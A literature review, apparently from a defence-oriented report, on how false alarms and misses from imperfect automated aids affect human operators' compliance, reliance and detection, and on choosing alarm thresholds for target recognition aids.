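*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people each supervised three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and caught fewer failures when workload was high. A display's reliability made little difference to how well they caught its failures, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three. The experiment doesn't show how someone with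 only 95% reliable displays would behave, because everyone was also watching one that failed often.

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. A false alarm puts something on the screen to check, but operators can find a miss only if they are still looking at the raw data.

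People who caught the errors looked at the centre feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often than those who missed them. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes around it. This fits the idea that they were checking more actively, but noticing the error could have caused part of the difference, since the two minutes include time after it happened.

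In *Near-Perfect Automation*, participants who noticed a failure trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who overlooked one trusted it more. To someone who never learns about the miss, the aid appears to have worked perfectly.

The 34% figure comes from one miss, so it partly depends on how hard that target was to see. To know how much of the problem came from the automation, we would also need to know what percentage of people would find the same target unaided. The automation did little harm if only 40% would find it, but a lot if 90% would.

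In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) compared failures of different kinds of aid. They gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed once. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or close to it and left the person to resolve the conflict. Another resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had both aids.

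When the resolving aid failed but the highlighting still worked, people noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving aid alone, and slightly fewer missed it. When highlighting was the only aid and failed, the share of people who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than among people whose resolving aid failed, and when both aids failed together, it was 15 points higher. Bowden and colleagues concluded that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. This is a concern for target recognition because a red box around a tank is also highlighting, and it can determine which objects operators look at even when the aid leaves the decision to them.

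Outside aviation, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) had people drive repeatedly with a reliable system that failed at the end of the final drive. About 86% intervened only once they had passed a speed limit sign and were speeding, and two participants hit an obstacle. Driving demands a faster response than judging a queue of images, so these rates don't apply to that task, but the study is another case in which a run of good performance left people poorly prepared for one failure.

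A more accurate aid can still be the better choice when the operator catches a smaller share of its misses. Suppose 1,000 targets pass in front of the sensors. If one aid misses 10% of them and the operator finds half of those, 50 targets get through. If a more accurate aid misses 1% and the operator finds only a third of those, about seven get through.

The danger is a sudden change in conditions. If snow raises the better aid's miss rate from 1% to 30% and the operator still finds only a third of the targets it misses, 200 of 1,000 targets go undetected. Operators might search harder once they noticed the change, but most of the new errors would be misses, which people in both of Foroughi's experiments were worst at noticing.

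## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

Two equally reliable aids can affect an operator's work in different ways. False alarms give the operator less reason to act on the next alert, while misses give less reason to assume that no alert means no target. Most research on these effects starts from Joachim Meyer's model of compliance and reliance, and much of the early evidence comes from Christopher Wickens's group at the University of Illinois.

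### Meyer's model

After an alert, the operator has to decide whether to drop the current task and act. How sensible that is depends on the PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. If most alerts are false, a sensible operator might finish answering a message first, inspect the raw data before acting, or ignore the alert. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, making operators respond slowly or not at all in the task that the aid supports.

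While the aid is silent, the operator has to decide whether to check the raw data anyway. This depends on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. An operator whose aid never misses a target can give full attention to messages and routes during silences, but one whose aid does miss targets has to keep going back to the images. Misses should therefore weaken reliance, and much of the harm should be to the operator's other tasks.

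What operators should do also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that overlooking a target does four times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. An operator who can't check an alert should act on it whenever the PPV is above 0.2, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Suppose also that looking at the raw data always reveals the truth, and does a tenth as much harm as acting on a false alarm. During silence, the operator should look whenever the chance of an unmarked target is above 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Under these assumptions, operators should keep complying with alerts despite many false alarms, but stop relying on silence once the NPV falls below 0.975.

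In its strictest form, the model predicts that false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. This holds for the predictive values, not for the numbers of errors, because misses can also lower the PPV. An aid with 40 hits and 10 false alarms has a PPV of 0.80. If 30 of those hits became misses, the PPV would fall to 0.50 with the same number of false alarms. The cleanest test therefore uses an aid that makes only one kind of error. If the aid never misses, its NPV is 1 however many false alarms it makes, and the operator has no reason to doubt it when it raises no alarm.

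### The first UAV experiments

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) report two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew one simulated UAV through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored gauges, with an auditory alert to help with the gauges. When the alert was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

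Dixon and colleagues were less sure of this later. In their next paper, written with McCarley, they said the same data showed that false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance, though the measures of the other tasks had been too insensitive to establish this.

Wickens and colleagues then repeated part of the work with 39 student pilots in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier. Failures lasted 30 seconds and began either while the pilot was just following the route (low workload) or inspecting a target through the camera (high workload).

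| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High workload** | | | | |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Mean response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| First look at the gauges after an alert | 19 s (after the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| **Low workload** | | | | |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
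| Viewing time spent on the camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The times of pilots' first looks at the gauges fit Meyer's account of compliance very well. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long. That aid gave only three false alarms, but the pilots had been warned to expect some, so part of the delay may have come from that warning rather than from experience with the aid.

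The delay probably explains many of the undetected failures. A pilot who first looked after 16 seconds had 14 seconds left to read the gauges and respond. Wickens and colleagues also estimated that these pilots spent an extra 7.5 seconds examining the gauges before they responded, presumably to make sure the alert was true. This estimate is rough because it compares average looking times with average response times. The two averages can't cover the same failures, since the unaided group took 19 seconds on average to look but only 11.5 seconds to respond.

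The eye movements also fit the account of reliance. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, yet still detected fewer failures under high workload. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* describes such behaviour as overcompensation, in which people who know that an alarm misses things can give the task more attention than it would need without the alarm.

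The evidence that this extra looking harmed the other tasks is much weaker. Pilots with the miss-prone aid found 61% of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89% for unaided pilots, but the differences among the four groups were only marginally significant (p = .10). The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they found the targets. Pilots with the two imperfect aids differed only marginally in how long they viewed the camera image (p = .06). Neither kind of error much affected the pilots' most important task, flying to each command target and reporting on it.

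The samples were also small. The reported statistics imply that the analysis of failure detection included only 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The difference between 42% and 58% has a reported p of .04, which appears to come from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about .07. The evidence that false alarms slow people's responses is stronger (p < .01) than the evidence that they cause more undetected failures than misses do.

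One result didn't fit the model. When there was no alert, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect aid, and about as much as those without an aid, even though their aid missed only one failure in ten. Wickens and colleagues suggested that the false alarms had made pilots suspicious of the system in general. The one miss could also have contributed, so a better test needed an aid that never missed.

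### A cleaner test

Dixon and colleagues ran that test with 32 students and the two "60% reliable" aids described earlier, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on its target while watching a gauge that the experimenters had made hard to read. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, and both changed on every trial. Students had to work out the limits, remember them, and compare them with a reading that combined a bar for thousands and a needle for hundreds.

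Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and any failure or false alarm began between five and 12 seconds in. The experimenters measured how well students tracked the ball before that moment. Poor tracking then suggests that a student was paying attention to the gauge even though the aid was silent.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
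| Agreed with a correct alert | | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | | | 35% | |
| Agreed with a correct silence | | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | | | | 5% |
| Response time after a correct alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses affected behaviour as Meyer's model predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid, so misses did not measurably weaken compliance. Misses did weaken reliance, because these students overruled the aid 18% of the time when it was correctly silent. They also caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

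False alarms weakened compliance, again as predicted. With the false-alarm-prone aid, students took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as with the perfect aid. Despite this caution, they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Together, the agreement rates imply that they reported a failure on roughly 30% of the trials without one, compared with 18% for the miss-prone aid and 7% for the perfect aid. Their sensitivity was significantly lower than that of students with no aid.

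The tracking result is contested. Mean error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid. These two did not differ significantly, but together their error was significantly higher than with no aid. Dixon and colleagues give the other means as 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but describe tracking as slightly better with the perfect aid, so they probably transposed these two numbers in their technical report. The main comparison doesn't depend on this. Even on trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing failed, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect aid (p < .01). The false-alarm-prone aid was always correct when silent, so under Meyer's model the students could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded.

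### Why would false alarms affect behaviour during silence?

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The simplest is that the frequent sounds alone may have disrupted the tracking. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 trials, the perfect aid on 40 and the miss-prone aid on eight. The researchers suggest testing this explanation by giving each group the same number of attention-grabbing events.

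Another explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Someone who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, but may not notice a miss until the trial is over, if at all. After enough obvious errors, students may have decided that the aid was bad and distrusted it whether or not it gave an alert.

The remaining possibility is that students read the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert more quickly. The authors doubted this because these students responded more slowly than any other group, but it may deserve more weight. An alert came on nine trials out of ten, and to judge it a student had to know the limits for that trial. Working them out early would be sensible even for someone who trusted the aid's silence completely, and the student would still need time to read the needle when the alert came. Looking only at the silent trials does not rule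 this out, because a student couldn't know at the start of a trial that no alert was coming. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that false alarms take up attention between alerts, but not that they make people doubt the aid when it is silent.

Dixon and colleagues point out that a single overall level of trust in the aid could produce the one-sided pattern, without separate kinds of trust in alerts and in silence. If misses lowered that trust only a little, the loss might be visible in reliance but too small to detect in compliance. In this experiment, each student with the miss-prone aid heard only eight alerts, and the group accepted all of them. With compliance at 100%, the experiment could not show whether students would have been even more willing to comply without the misses.

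Dixon and colleagues report that two related experiments had results similar to those for tracking. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson gave people an unreliable aid for a difficult target search and found that its false alarms disrupted the other task at least as much as its misses did. Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects when participants supervised several UAVs. Both experiments are closer to the work of someone who judges images from four vehicles than monitoring a gauge is.

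### Evidence for separate effects

Other researchers found the separation that Meyer's model predicts. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which 88 participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system. Everyone used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mostly false alarms for half of the participants and mostly misses for the other half. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

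The experiment also tested whether trust explained these effects. Trust ratings accounted for part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence favoured trust playing no such role in the link between misses and reliance. The researchers concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. This makes sense if people check the raw data when the aid is silent simply because somebody has to find what it misses, whether or not their trust in it has changed.

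Even here, the separation was not complete. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports on the same 88 participants in more detail. Among the half in a high-risk group, false alarms were indirectly linked to reliance through people's trust in how the system worked, which in turn depended on how well they thought it performed. So when the stakes are high, false alarms may weaken reliance by damaging the system's general reputation, even if the overall effect is too small to detect.

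Schuler also found that people adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence independently, according to the aid's PPV and NPV. The 125 participants searched images for threats while doing a tracking task and got feedback after every trial.

### Evidence that misses matter more

The Illinois experiments suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses, but a group in Berlin found that people were more sensitive to misses. In *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?* (2010), Gérard and Manzey reported that lowering the PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) by 20 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.7, reduced compliance by about 25%. Lowering the NPV (the share of silences that are correct) by only five points, from 0.98 to 0.93, reduced reliance by about as much.

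*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, using the simulated chemical plant described earlier. An alarm system judged the quality of each container of product and showed a red light for a fault or a green light for no fault. Participants decided whether to rework the container or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals.

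In the second experiment, 80 participants could also inspect the raw data, which took about eight seconds and stopped them from ordering. They checked green lights significantly more often at an NPV of 0.93 (three or four misses per 100 containers) than at 0.98 (about one). False alarms were slightly rarer in the group with more misses, so they can't explain the extra checking. When 90% of alarms were correct, participants often accepted the 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when only 10% were correct, they hardly ever accepted the same risk of letting a bad one pass. The payment scheme penalised both errors equally.

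Published experiments as a whole weakly support the same pattern. Schuler combined earlier results and found that people checked an aid's judgments less often as its predictive values rose. The relationship was steeper for silence (coefficient −0.90) than for alerts (−0.52), but the difference was only marginal (p = .08).

### Rice's account

Stephen Rice's work falls between strict independence and a single overall level of trust. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) asked people to decide whether each image in a series contained an enemy target. An aid gave its recommendation before each image appeared. Rice and Hunt varied the aid's reliability and the type of error, then compared the results with four theoretical models. Only a multiple-process model, in which false alarms and misses affect people in different ways, fitted the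 data.

In another experiment published that year, Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced reliance, as Meyer's model predicts. False alarms also slightly reduced reliance, and misses slightly reduced compliance, which the model does not predict. These results are important for target recognition because the participants were judging images, while most of the early evidence came from studies that used gauges.

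| | Did false alarms weaken reliance? | Did misses weaken compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Wickens, gauges | Perhaps | No |
| Wickens and colleagues, gauges | Probably | No |
| Dixon and colleagues, hard-to-read gauge | Yes | No |
| Rice, aerial photographs | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly |
| *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, signalling system | No overall effect | No |
| Manzey and colleagues, alarm without raw data | No sign of it | No sign of it |

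In all of these experiments, false alarms weakened compliance and misses weakened reliance. The results differ mainly on whether false alarms also weaken reliance.

### What may explain the conflict

Salience is one likely reason. In the Illinois experiments, the aid made a sound for a false alarm but gave no signal for a miss. In the chemical plant, every judgment produced a light, so a wrong green light was as visible as a wrong red one. During practice, a buzzer also marked every wrong decision, and the experimenters then told participants exactly how many errors of each kind to expect. Rice and McCarley found in 2011 that the one-sided effect of false alarms shrank when the aid did not present them as explicit messages, which supports this explanation. Feedback alone does not remove the effect, because the students Dixon and colleagues tested also learned after each trial whether they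 had answered correctly.

The experiments also differ in how much time and effort it takes to check. A pilot can glance at a gauge in a moment, so even vague unease about an aid could add many glances. Checking a container in the chemical plant took eight seconds of deliberate work, so people probably needed a better reason to do it. This is a plausible explanation for why false alarms led to extra checks in Illinois but had no visible effect on reliance in Berlin, though none of the experiments varied the time and effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

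Access to raw data made a large difference to compliance. In the first chemical plant experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, an extreme form of the "cry-wolf" effect. In the second experiment, participants could check, and nobody whose alarms had one of the two lowest PPVs ignored that many. Most inspected the raw data instead, which took time. So when participants did not comply with a correct alarm, they missed the fault in the first experiment but would usually have found it after a delay in the second.

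Access to raw data affected reliance in the opposite direction. Without it, participants overruled fewer than 10% of green lights until the NPV dropped to 0.41, but with it they became warier at 0.93. Checking a green light takes only eight seconds, while someone who can't check it can act on a doubt only by reworking a container that is probably fine.

The error rates and the mix of errors differed too. Dixon and colleagues used an aid that gave a false alarm on 80% of the trials without a failure, and an aid that bad is more likely to cause general distrust. In the chemical plant, the groups with the least trustworthy alarms had the most trustworthy green lights, because both depended on how often faults occurred. This pairing could have hidden a small effect of false alarms on reliance, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to detect such effects.

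### False alarms in pictures with several objects

An operator who judges tanks in drone images shares features with participants in several of these experiments. The operator can check the raw data, but a close look may not settle whose tank it is. False alarms may be so damaging because they are conspicuous, and they are much less conspicuous if the operator can't recognise them even after checking. The operator would then keep complying with a poor aid for longer, and the harm would come from accepting its mistakes rather than distrusting it.

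Meyer's model deals with whether the operator acts on an alert. A box also marks a location, which an alert about a gauge does not need to do, so it can affect where the operator looks. If the box marks the wrong object when a real target is elsewhere in the picture, an error researchers call a miscue, the operator may spend the available time looking at the box.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed data from 99 professional airport security screeners. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in realistic X-ray images of cabin baggage and had up to 15 seconds per image. A simulated detector put red frames around possible explosives. It correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and produced 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct.

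The researchers varied only where the false alarms appeared. One group saw them only in bags with nothing prohibited inside, another saw them only in bags that held a gun or a knife outside the detector's frame (miscues), and a third saw half of each. Screeners missed more knives when the detector produced miscues, even though they knew that a frame could be wrong while a weapon lay elsewhere in the bag. The researchers had expected the problem to be worse for knives than for guns, which are easier to see.

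The detector detected only explosives, so its failure to mark a knife did not count as an error. A target recognition aid trained on tanks could create the same problem if it boxed a farm truck and left the missile launcher parked next to it unmarked. The usual counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections would not reveal the problem, because they were the same for all three versions of the detector in the screeners' experiment.

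## Where to set the aid's alarm threshold

However sensitive the software is, the designer must decide how much evidence it needs before it marks an object. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for a detector that works alone, but a target recognition aid works with an operator, whose behaviour also changes with the threshold.

### The textbook optimum

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how much each outcome matters:

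β = [P(no target) / P(target)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β is a likelihood ratio. A score has a ratio of 2 if a target is twice as likely as a non-target to produce it. The aid should mark every object whose score has a ratio above β. This threshold should be higher when targets are rare and lower when misses do serious harm.

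The formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from marking an object. Marking a target gains the value of a hit and avoids the penalty for a miss. Marking a non-target loses the value of a correct rejection and incurs the penalty for a false alarm. Marking is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and Bayes' theorem turns that condition into the formula.

For the aid with a d' of 2.56, suppose that the base rate is 1%, that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that correct judgments have no value beyond avoiding these harms. Then β = 99 × 1/50 = 1.98. The aid should find about 84.5% of targets and mark about 6.1% of everything else. The table compares this threshold with three others for 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. One unit is the harm done by one false alarm.

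| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 40.6 | 99 | 2,130 |
| 0.845 (optimum) | 0.061 | 15.5 | 602 | 1,380 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 990 | 1,490 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 1 | 4,020 | 4,070 |

Even at the optimal threshold, the PPV is only 0.12, so about seven of every eight marks are wrong. This is because targets are rare and missing one is serious enough to justify many false alarms.

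The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) derives the same rule for medical screening tests and expresses it using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The best threshold is the point where the slope of the curve equals β. In the example, loosening the threshold from that point enough to raise the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 99 false alarms, which lose 99 units, and finds about two more targets, which gain 99 units. At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the slope is only 1, so the same increase still loses 99 units but finds only one more target, worth 50.

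The optimal threshold depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of objects were targets, β would fall to 0.18, and the same aid should find 97% of targets and mark 27% of everything else. A threshold chosen for a crowded front line would therefore be far too loose for a search over empty country.

### Adding the operator

The formula assumes that somebody acts on every alert, but in practice operators comply less as false alarms become more common. Suppose, for illustration, that operators act on 95% of true alerts at the textbook optimum but 80% when the false-alarm rate is 0.10. Suppose also that every false alarm still takes one unit of the operator's time, and that a target is lost if the operator ignores its alert.

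At the textbook optimum, the aid and this operator would together lose 19.7 targets, compared with 15.5 for the aid alone, and the total cost would rise to about 1,590. At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, they would lose 28 targets, compared with 10 for the aid alone, at a total cost of 2,390. With this looser threshold, the aid detects more targets but the pair finds fewer. The total cost was only 8% higher than at the textbook optimum when the aid worked alone, but it is 50% higher with this operator.

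The textbook optimum may no longer be the best threshold either. If compliance followed a straight line through the two assumed points, it would reach 100% at a false-alarm rate of about 0.048. At that setting, the aid would find 81.5% of targets, the operator would act on all of them, and the total cost would be about 1,400, so a threshold slightly stricter than the textbook optimum would be better. No experiment has established such a line for target recognition, so a designer would have to measure compliance at several thresholds.

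The best threshold also depends on how many of the aid's missed targets the operator finds. If the operator finds half of them, the average loss from a miss by the aid falls from 50 units to 25. For an operator who acts on every alert, the best threshold then gives a hit rate of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.03. But operators may search less as the aid misses fewer targets, so the designer can't assume that they will find the same share of missed targets at every threshold.

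### When a false alarm can lead to a strike

A false alarm does little harm only if the operator rejects it after a few seconds of checking. If the operator confirms it, the result may be a strike on a friendly tank or a family's car, so a false alarm can be worse than a miss. If it were 50 times as bad, β would be 4,950 and the aid would find about 2% of targets, so using it would be hardly better than switching it off.

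The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how often the operator confirms false marks. Suppose that checking a mark carries a penalty of 1 unit, a miss 50 and a strike on the wrong object 1,000. If the operator confirms 5% of false marks, the average penalty for a false alarm is 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51 units, about the same as for a miss. The best threshold for the aid then gives a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. If the operator confirms 0.5% of false marks, the average penalty falls to 6 units, and the best threshold gives a hit rate of 0.62 and a false-alarm rate of 0.012.

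These figures are invented, but they show that having a person review every mark does not by itself justify a loose threshold. The designer needs to know how often that person confirms a false mark. In the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge, students accepted 35% of false alarms.

A stricter threshold could also make the operator's check worse, since operators scrutinise alerts less when most of them are correct. In this example, the stricter threshold would still be safer. At the original optimum, an operator who confirmed 5% of the 602 false marks would authorise about 30 wrong strikes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001, an operator who confirmed every mark without checking would authorise only about ten.

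The harm an error does also depends on what the mark is for. Corner marks that draw the operator's eye to a vehicle can have a low threshold, but a recommendation to authorise a strike on that vehicle should require much stronger evidence.

### Evidence for accepting more false alarms

The best experimental evidence for a looser threshold comes from aviation. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch a small traffic display while using a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a stand-in for flying. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. Pilots had to click on any that would pass within three nautical miles, and an imperfect alert helped them spot these conflicts.

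Twelve pilots used an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In a second experiment, another twelve used an alert with a lower threshold and four times as many false alarms as misses. The counts below for the second alert come from Colcombe's 2006 dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, on which the article is based, because they fit the reported d' better than the counts in the article's table.

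| | Equal errors | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hits / misses | 36 / 10 | 36 / 4 |
| False alarms / correct rejections | 10 / 24 | 16 / 24 |
| Alert's d' | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| PPV | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Pilots' d' with the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

Pilots with the looser alert detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better. Their responses were slightly slower, by about a second, in some conditions, including when tracking was easy. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are right to prefer false alarms to misses.

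Their explanation for the better tracking is that pilots who expected few misses could stop watching the traffic and attend to the cursor. One result supports this. With the ordinary two-state alert, pilots in the second experiment took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to conflicts that the alert had missed, as if they had been watching less closely. But the eye tracking in Colcombe found no difference between the experiments in how long pilots looked at each display. The pilots may have thought less about the traffic while looking at it just as much, though that is hard to test. (The dissertation's abstract says that more false alarms worsened tracking, which contradicts its own results.)

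The large gain in accuracy is harder to explain. If the pilots' errors were independent of the alert's, the formula for an ideal pair implies that pilots who reached a d' of 3.38 with an alert whose d' was 1.54 had a d' of at least 3.0 on their own. The other group reached only 1.89 with its alert's help. Either the pilots in the second experiment judged the traffic far better, or the two groups differed from the start. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, which made them easier to recognise. Waiting does not make a tank in a still picture easier to recognise in this way.

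About half of the aircraft in these experiments were conflicts. If only 1% had been, the looser alert's PPV would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.69. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with much lower thresholds or very rare events. Their study provides good evidence for tolerating three false alarms in ten alerts, but little evidence about tolerating nine in ten.

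Frequent false alarms may do less harm if the alert is silent. With the looser threshold, tracking was marginally worse when a voice announced conflicts than when a coloured border appeared (p = .09).

### A gunner who also controls a robot

In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) tested target recognition itself. Twenty-four students acted as gunners in a simulated armoured vehicle that followed a route for about 15 minutes. They had to engage ten enemy targets and report ten civilians while searching for other targets through a ground robot and answering a question every 33 seconds.

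An aid indicated the direction of enemy targets with an icon and a vibrating belt. Half of the student gunners had an aid that produced ten hits, eight false alarms and two correct rejections. The other half had one that produced two hits, eight misses and ten correct rejections. Both aids were 60% reliable, and their mix of errors matched that of the two aids in the hard-to-read gauge experiment. Neither aid cued civilians, so the number of civilians the gunners reported is a rough measure of how much attention they paid to the scene.

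| Average over three robot tasks | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy targets found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians reported | 36% | 49% |
| Targets found with the robot | 77% | 76% |
| Questions answered correctly | 78% | 83% |

Chen and Terrence do not report a significant overall difference between the aids on any of these measures. The false-alarm-prone aid cued every enemy target, yet gunners found only two thirds of them, compared with more than 80% in an earlier experiment with a perfect aid. Ignored alerts probably caused some of the shortfall, although lack of time may also have contributed.

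The civilians matter to a designer because a mistaken strike could kill them. An aid that helps operators find more enemies may do so partly by drawing their attention away from everyone else. With 12 people per aid, these averages can only suggest such a trade-off.

The clearest differences appeared when Chen and Terrence divided the students by *attentional control*, the ability to focus attention and switch it between tasks, which the students rated in themselves on a 21-item questionnaire. Students with low scores found more enemy targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those with high scores found more with the miss-prone aid. The same pattern appeared in the search with the robot.

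Chen and Terrence suggest that people who find it hard to handle several tasks at once rely on whatever help is available. They follow alerts even when many are false, which works well if the aid never misses a target. If it does miss some, they are too ready to assume that no alert means no target. People who are confident that they can handle several tasks search for targets themselves, which protects them from the aid's misses, but they ignore alerts that would have helped them.

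This would explain why experiments disagree about which error is worse, but the evidence is weak. Dividing 24 students by both aid and attentional control leaves about six in each group. The interaction for civilians is also weaker than reported, since F(1, 16) = 3.6 corresponds to a p of about .08, not below .05.

Which aid worked better also depended on the robot task. When students drove the robot by hand, they found more targets through it with the false-alarm-prone aid (77% against 64%). When the robot drove itself and they examined its images, they found more with the miss-prone aid (74% against 64%). The second task is closer to supervising UAVs, but one reversal in a small experiment isn't enough evidence for setting a threshold.

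### Four robots and an imperfect planner

Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, used a task closer to the job of an operator with four vehicles. Forty people each supervised four ground robots and searched their video for insurgents without a recognition aid. A software agent called RoboLeader proposed new routes when a robot had to avoid a danger or investigate an area. Participants were split into four groups of ten, in which the agent was either 60% or 90% reliable and made either false alarms or misses. They also monitored gauges and answered questions.

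A fuller account, reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), reports that people with the miss-prone agent found significantly fewer insurgents and made a smaller share of the necessary route changes than people with the false-alarm-prone agent. But they answered about 35% of questions about the mission correctly, compared with about 20% for the other group. Presumably they had watched the map for events the agent might miss, which left them less time for the video.

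These results favour a looser threshold, but the reason may not apply to target recognition. A coloured square appeared on the map for every real event but not for false alarms, so operators could spot an unnecessary route change at a glance. If operators can't tell whose tank the aid has boxed even after a close look, false alarms take longer to check and operators accept more of them.

The comparison also wasn't quite fair to the miss-prone agent. Each of its scenarios contained ten real events, compared with five for the false-alarm-prone agent, so its users had more work whatever errors it made. The researchers doubt that the extra route changes explain the difference, because people whose agent left them eight routes to change found about as many insurgents as those left with two. But both of those groups had ten events to watch for, so the number of events could still have had an effect.

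The experiment repeated only half of the pattern found among the gunners. People with low attentional control again did worse with misses. When the miss-prone agent was 60% reliable, they changed 60% of the routes, compared with 73% for people with high attentional control. At 90% reliability, the two groups did equally well. But people with high attentional control did not tend to disregard a false-alarm-prone aid, as the gunners with high attentional control had. Choosing a threshold to suit an operator's questionnaire score would therefore be premature.

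### Trust ratings may not reveal a bad threshold

Participants' trust in RoboLeader did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error, although their behaviour did. An experiment on mine detection produced a similar result for trust in a target recognition aid. Fifty people from a pool of psychology students looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. They gave a first answer, saw advice from the aid and from a supposed human teammate, whose advice was scripted, and then gave a final answer.

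For one group, the aid gave false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other group, these rates were reversed. The teammate made the two errors equally often, and the aid and the teammate were each right about 70% of the time. Trust in the aid fell during the experiment, but it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .47).

The threshold also affected participants' trust in their human teammate and confidence in themselves. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms trusted their teammate less (p = .049). Their self-confidence stayed about the same, while it rose among those whose aid erred mostly by missing mines. The researchers suggest that this second group noticed possible mines the aid had left unmarked and credited themselves and their teammate.

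Participants got no feedback after the practice trials, so they often couldn't know that an alert was false. Operators of a real aid may not know either if nobody tells them what a marked object turned out to be. The experiment had 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference in trust. Its published results don't include how often people followed the advice.

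## How many vehicles and tasks to give one operator

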